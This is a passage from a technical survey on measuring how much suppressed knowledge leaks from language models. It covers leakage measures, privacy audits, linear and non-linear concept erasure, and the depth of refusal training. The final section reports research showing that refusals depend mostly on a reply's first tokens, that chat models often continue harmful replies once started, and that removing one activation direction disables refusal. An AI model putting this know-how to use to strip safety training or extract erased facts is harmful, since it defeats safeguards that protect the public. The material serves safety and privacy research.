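| Additive leakage if a wrong guess costs 1 | 0.05 | 0.64 |

The last row is for an adversary who gains 1 from a right guess, loses 1 from a wrong one and may abstain for 0. Before seeing a reply, guessing has an expected value of $\tfrac14 - \tfrac34 = -\tfrac12$, so the adversary abstains and the gain is zero. After seeing the reply, the adversary guesses only if the answer has appeared. Only additive leakage is defined here because the gain before the reply is zero.

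The figures in the twenty-reply column depend heavily on the replies being independent. A second model that always answers the same 5% of questions and never answers the rest would leak exactly as much in one reply as the first model, averaged over many questions. But nineteen more replies would add nothing, and the best guess would still be right 28.75% of the time. An auditor who collects one reply per question cannot tell the two models apart, which is a reason to use measures such as leak@k that draw several.

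### Why one fact is not enough

An auditor can sample thousands of replies to one question, but they all belong to the same row of the channel, because training gave the model only one value of the secret. If a model always says that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, it may have learned the year, or it may give 1948 as the founding date of everything. To tell which, the auditor would need to know how the model would reply in Deeb and Roger's imagined world, where the year is 1949.

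Auditors who test whether an example was in a model's training data faced the same difficulty, and used to train hundreds of models with and without a chosen example. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes a way to test many examples with one model instead. The auditor tosses a separate coin for each of $m$ examples to decide whether to include it, trains the model on the included examples, and uses the model to score all $m$. The auditor then guesses that the highest-scoring examples were in the training data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and abstains on the rest.

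They use the accuracy of these guesses to test differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. In its simplest form, the guarantee implies that each guess is right with probability at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

If the auditor does significantly better, $\varepsilon$ must be larger than claimed. Steinke and colleagues prove that including $m$ examples independently in one run is essentially as good as making $m$ independent runs. Their audit of an image classifier showed that $\varepsilon$ was at least 1.8, while the mathematical analysis of the training guaranteed that it was at most 4.

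The same method works for facts. An auditor can ask one model 1,000 questions about suppressed facts and treat each pair of correct answer and model output as one example from a shared channel. A model that always picks option B will be right on about a quarter of the questions but will show zero leakage.

Pooling, however, averages over the questions, so one fully exposed fact among 1,000 hardly changes the result. An auditor of real facts also has to assume the independence that coin tosses guarantee in Steinke and colleagues' method, because real facts, such as the year the World Health Organization was founded, aren't set at random. Two questions that depend on the same piece of knowledge provide less evidence than two separate ones. Shuffling the options makes the correct letter random, but a reader may still be able to guess the answer from its content. Invented facts are better here,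 because an auditor who controls the training can draw each fictitious author's birthplace at random before training begins.

Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) note in *Detectability without Interference* that even randomly included examples can interfere with one another when inserted in the same run, which makes each harder to detect and weakens the audit. To reduce this interference, they design the examples to be as unrelated as possible in the model's internal representation. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that one-run audits can underestimate the true privacy loss even when the auditor tunes every setting carefully.

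### Estimating the best guess with nearest neighbours

The obvious way to estimate leakage from a set of examples is to count how often each secret occurs with each observable. This works when there are few possible observables. But the counts give no information about an observable that isn't in the examples, and almost every long reply from a language model is new.

Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019), in *F-BLEAU*, estimate the error of the best possible guess by training a classifier to make the guess. Their nearest-neighbour rule takes a new observable, finds the most similar one in the training examples, and guesses the secret that produced it. A second rule takes a vote among the $k$ most similar examples, where $k$ grows with the size of the training set but becomes an ever smaller share of it. Both rules are universally consistent, under conditions that differ slightly: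 whatever the system, their error approaches the lowest possible error as the number of examples goes to infinity. The tool trains these rules on part of the data and measures their error on the rest. If that error is $R$ and the error of guessing from the prior alone is $R_0$, the estimated min-entropy leakage is

$$\log_2\frac{1-R}{1-R_0}.$$

Using the similarity between outputs can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. In one synthetic system with 100 secrets and 10,000 possible outputs, outputs from the same secret tended to lie close together. Counting needed 35,016 examples to get within 5% of the true error, while the nearest-neighbour rule needed 333. In a noisier version, the nearest-neighbour rule needed about 153,000, nearly the same as counting, and the vote needed 68,000.

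Cherubin and colleagues also built a system to defeat the method, in which neighbouring outputs always come from opposite secrets. Both rules then needed more examples than counting did, and for a while the vote did worse than random guessing. For a language model, the method would therefore need a good measure of how similar two replies are, and replies with nearly the same wording can give opposite answers.

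In a test on real data, the secret was which of 400 squares of San Francisco a person was in, and the observable was the person's location with random noise added. With the strongest noise, the true leakage was 1.99 bits. F-BLEAU estimated 1.86 bits, and an older tool based on counting estimated 2.59. Counting probably overestimates because most of the 115,600 possible outputs appear once or not at all, and an output seen only once seems to identify a single secret. F-BLEAU tests its guessing rule on fresh examples, where such coincidences don't improve the guesses.

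Another test used response times from European passports, which had once let an attacker recognise a particular passport. After engineers added a delay as a defence, the older tool found no evidence of leakage in two of four cases. In those two cases, F-BLEAU's classifier was right 51% and 54% of the time, where chance is 50%, and Cherubin and colleagues take this to show that the attacks work. That is too confident for the 51% result, because the data held only about 1,000 examples, and random guessing would score at least 51% on 1,000 examples roughly one time in four. Cherubin and colleagues acknowledge that the method provides no confidence intervals.

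### Learning what other adversaries would do

F-BLEAU covers only an adversary who wants to guess the exact secret in one try. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (Romanelli and Palamidessi, 2020) extends the approach to any gain function by changing the training data. A classifier normally learns from pairs of an observable and the secret behind it. The method replaces each pair with copies labelled with actions instead of the secret, and the number of copies for each action equals its gain for that secret. If one action gains 5 and another gains 1, the pair becomes five copies labelled with the first action and one labelled with the second. The most frequent label for an observable is then the action with the highest expected gain, so any standard classifier can learn it. The method then measures the learned rule's gain on fresh, unmodified pairs.

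When the adversary may abstain, the auditor first adds 1 to every gain, because the number of copies cannot be negative. A right guess is then worth 2, abstaining 1 and a wrong guess 0, so each example produces two copies labelled with the right answer and one labelled "abstain". Among four refusals, one for each possible answer, every answer appears twice and "abstain" appears four times, so the classifier learns to abstain. When the model states an answer, that answer outnumbers "abstain" by two to one, so the classifier learns to guess it. The expected gain in the 5% example is 1.05, and subtracting the prior value of 1 leaves the same additive leakage of 0.05.

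Romanelli and Palamidessi's statement that adding a constant has no consequences for leakage is true only of additive leakage. In the example, multiplicative leakage is undefined before the shift. Adding 1 makes it $\log_2 1.05$, or 0.07 bits, and adding 2 instead would make it 0.04 bits.

The paper also describes a version for auditors who can choose the system's secrets. The auditor draws an action with probability proportional to its expected gain, then draws a secret to match and runs the system on it. This keeps the training set small when gains are large, but adds noise. A finished language model's facts are already fixed, so an auditor can use only the copying version.

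Four experiments tested the method on adversaries with different aims. The first adversary had two guesses at a number between 0 and 9, and the second gained more the closer its guess came to a person's true location. The third cared most about finding patients with serious heart conditions, and the fourth wanted the next bit of a password from the time a login check took. Neural networks did better than nearest neighbours in all four experiments. Counting was far less accurate in the first experiment, which had 16,000 possible outputs, but was competitive in the location experiment, which had only 400.

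Leakage estimates can still miss rare events with high gains. Romanelli and Palamidessi consider a password checker that reports only success or failure. Success is so rare that the training data will almost certainly not include it, and the estimated gain will then be zero even if a success would be extremely valuable. A model that reveals a dangerous answer once in 10,000 replies poses the same problem, since an auditor who draws 1,000 replies has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer.

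### From accuracy to bits

Many tests of language models report only an accuracy. Fano's inequality links accuracy to mutual information. Let $e$ be the probability that a guess is wrong, $M$ the number of possible secrets, and $h(e)$ the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $e$. In the full form, which *An Extension of Fano's Inequality for Characterizing Model Susceptibility to Membership Inference* (2020) applies to membership,

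$$H(X|Y) \le h(e) + e\log_2(M-1).$$

The left side is the uncertainty that remains about the secret. To settle it, someone who knows the guess would have to learn whether it was right, which takes $h(e)$ bits on average. If it was wrong, they would also have to learn which of the other $M-1$ values is correct. For a uniform secret, rearranging gives a lower limit on the Shannon leakage:

$$I(X;Y) \ge \log_2 M - h(e) - e\log_2(M-1).$$

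In the 5% example, an accuracy of 28.75% implies at least 0.005 bits of leakage, but the true leakage is 0.10 bits. After twenty replies, the accuracy is 73%, which implies at least 0.73 of the true 1.28 bits. These lower bounds are well below the true leakage because accuracy does not show which guesses the attacker was certain about. An auditor who also has the attacker's probabilities can usually find a tighter lower bound.

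The inequality holds for bad guesses as well as good ones. With four options, the lower bound on leakage is zero at an accuracy of 25%, but $2 - \log_2 3 \approx 0.42$ bits at an accuracy of 0%. A model that reliably avoids the right option therefore leaks about four times as much, by Shannon's measure, as one that states it in 5% of replies.

A simpler version of the inequality, which *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) presents as standard, replaces $h(e)$ with its maximum of 1 bit. This version gives no useful bound for a yes-or-no secret such as membership, because the secret has only 1 bit. The full form gives a bound of $1-h(e)$ bits for such a secret.

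### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Vulnerability is the success rate of the best possible strategy, and a trained attacker uses just one strategy. Apart from sampling error, the attacker's success rate on fresh examples is therefore at most the vulnerability. If an attacker identifies 30% of 1,000 four-choice answers, the usual 95% margin is about 3 percentage points. The auditor can then be fairly confident that the true rate is above 27%, and so above the 25% expected by chance. If the attacker scores only 25%, there may be no leakage, or the attacker may be too weak to use what the model leaks.

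More data does not always close this gap. For example, two systems might each hold a secret bit and print a long string. The first chooses its string independently of the bit. The second uses an arbitrary hidden rule that assigns every possible string to 0 or 1, and prints a string that matches its bit. As long as no string appears twice, an auditor cannot tell the systems apart, because both produce new strings with bits that look random. Yet the best possible guess of the bit from the string is right half the time for the first system and every time for the second.

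Cherubin and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which all learning methods do equally well on unseen data if every possible system is equally likely. No estimator can therefore guarantee its accuracy on a finite sample, so they advise running several and keeping the one that converges fastest. They also mention a formula that turns the nearest-neighbour error into an upper bound on leakage, but it holds only in the limit of infinitely many examples. In that limit, a nearest-neighbour error of 40% for a yes-or-no secret would mean that no attacker errs less than about 28% of the time.

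Romanelli and Palamidessi prove bounds that apply to finite samples, relative to the set of rules the classifier can choose from. If that set includes every possible rule, the amount of training data their bound requires grows in proportion to the number of possible outputs. Collecting that much data is feasible for 128 response times but not for all possible paragraphs.

McAllester (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proves that no method that works for every distribution can use $N$ samples to establish, with high confidence, a lower bound on mutual information larger than the order of $\ln N$. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) makes the equivalent point that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the mutual information. With a thousand samples, such a method can certify roughly 10 bits at most. This limit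 hardly matters for a four-choice answer, which carries only 2 bits, but it rules out certifying directly that a model has leaked a long passage of text.

Useful upper bounds on leakage come from knowing how the system was built. In Steinke and colleagues' experiment, the guarantee of at most 4 came from a proof about the noise added during training, and no number of failed attacks could have established it. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) uses a generalised Fano's inequality to derive a cap on any attacker's advantage from a limit on the information leaked. Standard unlearning methods don't come with a proof of this kind.

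### Information that a limited observer can use

An auditor can say more by limiting the question to a particular kind of attacker. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define V-information for this purpose. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Each predictor $f$ takes the observable $y$ and gives a probability $f[y](x)$ to every value $x$ of the secret. The uncertainty that remains for the best predictor in the family is

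$$H_{\mathcal V}(X|Y) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[Y](X)\big],$$

and $H_{\mathcal V}(X)$ is the same quantity when the predictors receive no observable. V-information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Y\to X) = H_{\mathcal V}(X) - H_{\mathcal V}(X|Y).$$

The family of predictors must include ones that ignore the observable, so V-information is never negative. If the family contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. In terms of g-leakage, V-information measures how much the observable improves a forecast under the logarithmic score for an adversary limited to certain strategies.

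This addresses the problem that the product of two primes posed for the earlier measures. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a program that processes ordinary language can extract almost no information from an encrypted message but a great deal from the plain text. Decryption therefore creates usable information, although it cannot create mutual information.

For example, let the observable be two random bits, and let the secret be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The mutual information is 1 bit because the two bits determine the secret. But the best linear classifier gives each value of the secret a probability of one half, whatever the bits are, so the V-information is zero. Now suppose a further step adds the product of the two bits to the observable. The secret equals the sum of the bits minus twice the product, so a linear classifier can predict it with confidence arbitrarily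 close to 1. The V-information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit. The layers of a language model could likewise raise the V-information about a suppressed fact without raising the mutual information.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) defines concept erasure as successful when a chosen family of predictors can get almost no information about the erased attribute, as measured by V-information. For linear predictors, this condition is a form of linear guardedness.

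Limiting the family of predictors also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues prove that if the family is not too complex, the estimate from $n$ examples is close to the true V-information with high probability. For linear predictors, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Because the error is bounded in both directions, an auditor can put an upper bound on what linear attackers could read from a model's activations, but this bound does not cover attackers who use more powerful predictors.

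V-information also has a version for single examples, which compares the probability a trained predictor gives to the true secret with and without the observable. This can suggest which facts are exposed when the average looks low. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the value can be negative, when the predictor would do better ignoring the observable. It also warns against averaging the values over a subgroup and calling the result V-information. For example, training one predictor on all the suppressed questions and then averaging over the biology questions does not measure what a predictor trained on biology alone could use.

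## What does a guarantee against linear classifiers protect after concept erasure?

Concept erasure can bring one kind of leakage to exactly zero. It uses a formula to edit a model's activations so that linear predictors have no V-information about a chosen attribute. Most researchers have tried this on attributes such as gender or part of speech. The same mathematics would apply to a suppressed fact, with the correct option of a four-choice question as the attribute.

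*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) dates iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to 2020 and relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE) to 2022. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, deletes the direction in the activations that the classifier relies on, and repeats until new classifiers fail. RLACE trains a projection matrix and a linear classifier against each other. Both methods stop when the classifiers they have trained fail, which doesn't prove that every linear classifier would.

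*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) replaced the search with a formula called least-squares concept erasure. The paper compared this method with INLP by erasing 18 parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. INLP deleted 360 over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

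### Why equal averages defeat linear predictors

Let $R$ be the activation and $Z$ the attribute. A linear predictor computes a score $b + BR$ for each value of $Z$, where $b$ and $B$ are numbers chosen in training. Belrose and colleagues prove that three conditions are equivalent:

- For every convex loss, no linear predictor does better than the best constant, which ignores $R$.
- The average activation is the same for every value of $Z$.
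- The cross-covariance matrix $\Sigma_{RZ}$ is zero, meaning that no coordinate of $R$ tends to be higher or lower for any value of $Z$.

The first condition is their definition of linear guardedness. A loss is convex if the loss of the average of two predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, but the number of wrong guesses is not.

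Half of the proof uses the fact that the average of a convex loss is at least the loss at the average prediction (Jensen's inequality). A linear predictor's average output for a class is its output at that class's average activation. If all classes have the same average activation, this output is the same for every class, and a constant predictor that always gives it does at least as well as the linear one.

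For the other half, suppose that a constant predictor minimises cross-entropy. Then no small change to $b$ or $B$ lowers the loss. Setting both derivatives to zero and combining them gives, for each value $j$,

$$P(Z\neq j)\; c_j\,\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid Z\neq j]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid Z=j]\big)=0.$$

Here $c_j$ is how fast the loss rises with the score for $j$ when another value is correct. Since $c_j$ is never zero, the averages must be equal. The third condition follows because the covariance between a coordinate $R_i$ and the indicator for $Z=j$ is $P(Z=j)\,(\mathbb{E}[R_i\mid Z=j]-\mathbb{E}[R_i])$.

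A linear edit with matrix $A$ therefore guards the attribute exactly when $A\Sigma_{RZ}=0$. Multiplying everything by zero would do, but it would destroy the activation. LEACE is the edit that meets the condition with the smallest mean squared change:

$$e(r) = r - S^{+} P\, S\,(r-\mu).$$

The formula first subtracts the average activation $\mu$. The matrix $S$ then "whitens" the data, rescaling it so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. $P$ keeps only the part along directions where the class averages differ, and $S^{+}$ reverses the whitening. The formula then subtracts the result from the original activation. Erasing an attribute with four values removes at most three dimensions.

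Whitening lets the eraser use correlations between coordinates to change the activation less. Suppose an activation is $(z+n,\; n)$, where $z$ is the attribute, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $n$ is unrelated noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The class averages differ only in the first coordinate. Earlier methods used orthogonal projections, which here would give $(0, n)$. LEACE gives $(n, n)$, removing only $z$.

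In that example, the activations retain no information about $z$. The same is true whenever the activations for each value of $z$ follow a Gaussian distribution with the same spread, because equal averages then make the distributions identical. In general, distributions with equal averages can still differ in other ways, so the activations can still carry much information about $z$.

### The product of two coordinates

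Let $a$ and $z$ be independent, each +1 or −1 with probability one half, and let the activation be $(a,\; az)$. This is the earlier example of two bits that match or differ, written with signs. When $z$ is +1, the activation is $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$, and when $z$ is −1, it is $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$. The mean activation is $(0,0)$ in both cases, so linear guardedness holds and LEACE changes nothing.

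Multiplying the two coordinates gives $a^2z = z$ every time. As before, the linear V-information is zero and the Shannon leakage is 1 bit. The min-entropy leakage is also 1 bit, because the best guess goes from being right half the time to always being right.

Even here, a linear score can leak information once someone turns it into a yes-or-no guess. Take the rule "guess −1 if the second coordinate exceeds the first by more than 1, and otherwise guess +1". It is wrong only at $(1,-1)$, so it is right three times in four. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only convex losses, because the number of mistakes is not a convex loss. The guess alone has a min-entropy leakage of $\log_2 1.5 \approx 0.58$ bits and a Shannon leakage of about 0.31 bits. Ordinary logistic regression would not find this rule because it minimises a convex loss, so an auditor who relied on it would report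 chance accuracy.

### What a further classifier can recover

People usually erase an attribute so they can use the activations for something else. Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether the outputs of a classifier trained on the erased activations for another task can reveal the attribute. They studied log-linear models, which convert linear scores into probabilities, as a language model's last step does. Activations are log-linearly guarded if these models can extract less than a small amount $\varepsilon$ of V-information about the attribute.

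If both the attribute and the second classifier's output have only two values, the output provably reveals less than $\varepsilon$ about the attribute too. The proof assumes that every model in the family gives one of two fixed probabilities, depending on which side of a flat boundary the activation falls. Guessing the attribute from a yes-or-no output then amounts to using a flat boundary, and guardedness already limits what flat boundaries can reveal.

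The theorem depends heavily on this assumption. LEACE and RLACE guard against ordinary log-linear models, which can report any probability. The product example passes that test but fails the version that allows only two probabilities, because a flat boundary sorts three of its four points correctly. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this example, and a binary classifier can recover the 0.31 bits calculated above.

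Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a version stated in terms of accuracy. If the two values of the attribute are equally common and no linear classifier beats chance by $\varepsilon$ or more, then the output frequencies of any binary linear classifier differ between the two groups by at most $4\varepsilon$, summed over its two outputs.

With more than two outputs, the protection can fail completely. The four points of the product example lie in four different quadrants of the plane. A four-class model can have the weight vectors $(1,1)$, $(-1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$, all multiplied by a large number. Each class then has the highest score in its own quadrant, so the predicted class identifies the quadrant, which determines $z$. Although the scores are linear, picking the highest is a nonlinear step. The general theorem is that if flat boundaries can divide the data into regions with a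 single value of the attribute in each, some multiclass model has an output that reveals the attribute almost perfectly.

A language model's output layer chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and linear guardedness does not prevent the chosen token from depending on an erased concept. Earlier work had argued that the layer's linearity would prevent this.

The experiments used Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled with gender and profession. After RLACE erased gender from BERT's activations, log-linear models predicted gender at most 2 percentage points better than a constant guess. Across 15 pairs of professions, ordinary classifiers that told the two professions apart revealed very little about gender, while binary classifiers trained deliberately to reveal it revealed somewhat more. Multiclass classifiers, also trained to reveal gender, were allowed up to 64 output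 labels, but between four and eight were enough to recover almost all the information about gender. Because these classifiers were trained for that purpose, the result shows that the information is still there, but not that a normal profession classifier would expose it.

### An attribute that survives within each class

The original LEACE experiments gave some sign that ordinary classifiers can leak an erased concept. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations for biographies and measured the gap between how often a classifier correctly recognised each profession in men and in women. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure, but rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased activations. Predictions for people in the same profession still depended on gender, even though erasure had made the overall average activations of men and women equal.

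He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, explain why this can happen. They imagine a hospital that shares embeddings, the vectors an image model computes from chest X-rays, so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, because a tube reveals past treatment. In the 19,237 X-rays they used, 88% of the images with a tube also show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The diagnosis alone therefore reveals a good deal about whether a patient has a tube. The paper defines conditional leakage as what the embedding reveals about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

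The tube can't be erased both overall and within each diagnosis if a linear score is still to detect collapsed lungs from the embedding. Suppose that a linear score differs by $d$ on average between the two diagnoses and that, within each diagnosis, its average doesn't depend on the tube. Tubes are more common with collapsed lungs, so the average score for images with a tube differs from the average for the rest by $(0.88-0.11)\,d$. Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so $d$ must be zero too. A score that still detects collapsed lungs must therefore differ on average between patients with and without a tube within at least one diagnosis.

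The proposed alternative, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), equalises the averages within each diagnosis and keeps the difference that the diagnosis explains. The table gives the results on new images. Each number is the probability that a random positive image scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

| What the score predicts | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
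| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, with a linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, with a linear reader | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, with a neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with a score of 0.886, and after LEACE an attacker with only the embedding reaches 0.804. The 0.771 in the second row shows that the embedding still adds information, which a hospital would miss if it compared only the first two scores. LEACE also made collapsed lungs much harder for a linear classifier to detect, but hardly any harder for a neural network. Most of the diagnostic information was still in the embedding, in a form that linear classifiers could not use.

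Most of this leakage is non-linear, so the impossibility proof explains only a small part of it. When LEACE was fitted on the same images that were then attacked, which removes estimation error, a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis scored only 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups. Another experiment covered 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, using four image models. After LEACE, attackers scored between 0.860 and 0.900 within classes, but they did about as well without knowing the class. Conditional leakage becomes a separate concern when the attribute and the task are strongly associated, as they are in the X-rays.

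For suppressed knowledge, the equivalent mistake would be to erase the correct answer across all the biology questions in a test at once. Even a linear probe might still recover the answer among questions on a single topic, and an auditor who looked only at the pooled result would miss this.

Holsteg and colleagues tried to protect the task directly with SPLINCE (called SPLICE in an early version of the paper), an eraser that meets LEACE's condition and also keeps the covariance between the activations and the task label unchanged. But they prove that retraining a linear classifier without penalising large weights gives identical predictions for all erasers that delete the same directions. SPLINCE can still help when the later layers stay fixed, as they usually do in a language model. On the X-rays, He and colleagues found that SPLINCE came within 0.009 of LEACE for retrained linear readers.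 Since SPLINCE preserves the task signal by design, their proof also implies that it leaves a linear trace of the tube within at least one diagnosis.

A stronger kind of eraser, which they call distributional, aims to make the whole embedding statistically independent of the attribute. They analysed it by proof, without experiments. Suppose the tube and the diagnosis are associated. If an embedding is independent of the tube but still informative about the diagnosis, it must reveal something about the tube to anyone who knows the diagnosis.

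The same can happen when the task label and the attribute are independent. Suppose both are fair bits, and the embedding is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The embedding alone gives no information about the attribute, so the channel from attribute to embedding has zero capacity. But an adversary who also knows the task label can work out the attribute exactly. Capacity doesn't limit what this adversary can learn, because the channel's only noise is the task label, which the adversary already knows.

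### How far can non-linear erasure go?

One way to extend linear erasure is to apply it to non-linear features of the activations. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that this protects only against adversaries who are linear in the new features. In the product example, adding the product as a third coordinate gives $(a,\; az,\; z)$, and LEACE deletes the third coordinate. That leaves $(a,\; az,\; 0)$, and an attacker can still recover $z$ by multiplying the first two coordinates.

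The Obliviator method trains a network to reduce HSIC, a measure of dependence that adds up the covariances between many non-linear functions of the activation and of the attribute. With suitable families of functions, HSIC is zero only if the activation and the attribute are independent, but training has to estimate it from a finite sample.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information between the attribute $Z$ and the erased activation. It proves that the erased activation can then keep at most $H(R\mid Z)$ bits of information about the original activation $R$, where $H(R\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about $R$ that remains once $Z$ is known. If an activation has 10 bits of entropy and fully determines a fair one-bit attribute, the erased version can keep at most 9 bits of information about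 it.

An eraser can reach this limit in simple cases. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, two for each value of the attribute. Mapping one activation from each pair to one output and the other two to a second output keeps 1 bit of information and reveals nothing about the attribute. This construction requires a finite set of activations, with none shared between attribute values, and the same list of frequencies for each value. The frequencies must also be known, and for real embeddings they had to be estimated from samples. In synthetic tests, where the limits are known, LEACE and INLP left much of the information about the attribute, while two earlier non-linear methods removed it but also lost much of the other information.

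Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can feasibly stop a general non-linear adversary from recovering an erased attribute without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data was generated. Overwriting the entire activation would always remove the attribute, but it would remove everything else too. An activation could in principle hold the attribute in encrypted form, and they suspect that erasing an attribute is at least as hard as extracting it.

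*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) comes closer than earlier methods to the limit on what erasure can preserve. Its method trains one network to compress an activation into a code and another to reconstruct the activation from the code and the true attribute. Training penalises reconstruction errors and any dependence between the code and the attribute, as measured by the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). If the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the attribute, the code keeps everything that the limit allows. The proof assumes that the rest of the information in the activation is independent of the attribute, and the paper acknowledges that training is not guaranteed to achieve either perfect reconstruction or an independent code.

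On the biographies, neural probes identified gender from the code about 56% of the time, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. The code still predicted profession with about 74% accuracy, down from about 80% before erasure. These are good results, but a probe near chance is weak evidence of independence. On a set of tweets labelled by dialect, as a stand-in for race, one neural probe reached 52.9% accuracy and a nearest-neighbour rule reached 57.3%, compared with 50.1% for guessing. These accuracies correspond to about 0.08 and 0.19 bits of min-entropy leakage, a conversion the paper does not make. An auditor who used only that neural probe would have missed more than half of the leakage that the nearest-neighbour rule found.

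Simai and colleagues also tested for independence directly, by checking whether the measured dependence was larger than it was when the labels were randomly shuffled. If the code and the attribute were independent, about one test in 20 would detect dependence by chance. None of the 20 tests did with 1,000 tweets each, but 13 did with 5,000, so the code still carries some information about the attribute that the smaller tests missed.

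### Other data, other layers and the weights

LEACE's guarantee is exact only on the data used to fit the eraser. On new celebrity photographs, He and colleagues found that linear attackers scored between 0.538 and 0.554 instead of 0.5. The error grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of examples. Only about 100 of their X-rays without a collapsed lung showed a tube, which is few for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. New examples of the same kind are also an easier case than inputs of a different kind. If someone erases a fact using direct questions in English, the guarantee doesn't cover the same question in Finnish or inside a jailbreak, because the activations may follow a different distribution.

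Later layers are also a problem because they are nonlinear, so a layer that receives $(a,\; az)$ can make $z$ linearly readable again. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE at every layer, fitting each eraser on activations that the earlier erasers have already changed. They used it to remove linear information about parts of speech from LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Much of that increase may reflect how useful parts of speech are for predicting text, but it also suggests that erasing a broad concept can make a model much worse at prediction.

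A language model also computes a separate activation for each token, and its attention mechanism moves information between them. Simai and colleagues edited the last layer because attention to unedited tokens partly undoes an edit made earlier. Editing every token separately is not enough, even with a perfect non-linear eraser. For example, the activations for two tokens could be $a$ and $az$, each independent of $z$, and a later layer could still recover $z$ by combining them. The data-processing inequality would rule out recovery in all later layers only if the activations for all tokens were jointly independent of $z$.

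None of these theorems covers the weights. The layers before the eraser still compute the same activations, so by Deeb and Roger's definition the model has lost no information. A developer can merge the eraser into the weights of the next layer, but anyone with the model can still read the activations just before it. If the eraser is a separate matrix, it even helps them, because LEACE builds that matrix from $\Sigma_{RZ}$, so it shows the directions in which the answer was easiest to read.

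## How much do a model's answers leak after refusal training or unlearning?

Concept erasure limits what someone can read from a model's activations, but most users see only the model's replies. What information those replies leak depends on what the training changed.

### What refusal training changes

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that refusal training mainly changes how a reply begins. They studied the chat versions of two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and the base versions, which have had no safety training. On 330 harmful requests, the Llama chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma chat model with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. When the researchers compared token probabilities at every position in a harmful reply, each chat model differed greatly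 from its base model over the first few tokens and much less after that.

The opening words of a reply account for much of the safe behaviour. When the researchers began the base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Once a harmful reply had begun, the chat models continued it more than half the time. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests this is because the rest of a refusal is easy to predict from its first words, so training has little to correct in the later tokens.

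More recent work suggests that this depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages and nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens, compared with a standard method. *ShallowDefend* (2026) moves most of the change to an assessment that the model writes before deciding how to respond. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that when models reason in text before answering, the reasoning influences whether they refuse. The first words of the answer therefore matter less in these models.

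*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that, in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, one direction in the activations largely controlled refusal. The direction was computed from the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Removing it made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a request to list the health benefits of yoga. In the largest model of each family, removing the direction changed scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which covers misconceptions and conspiracy theories, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

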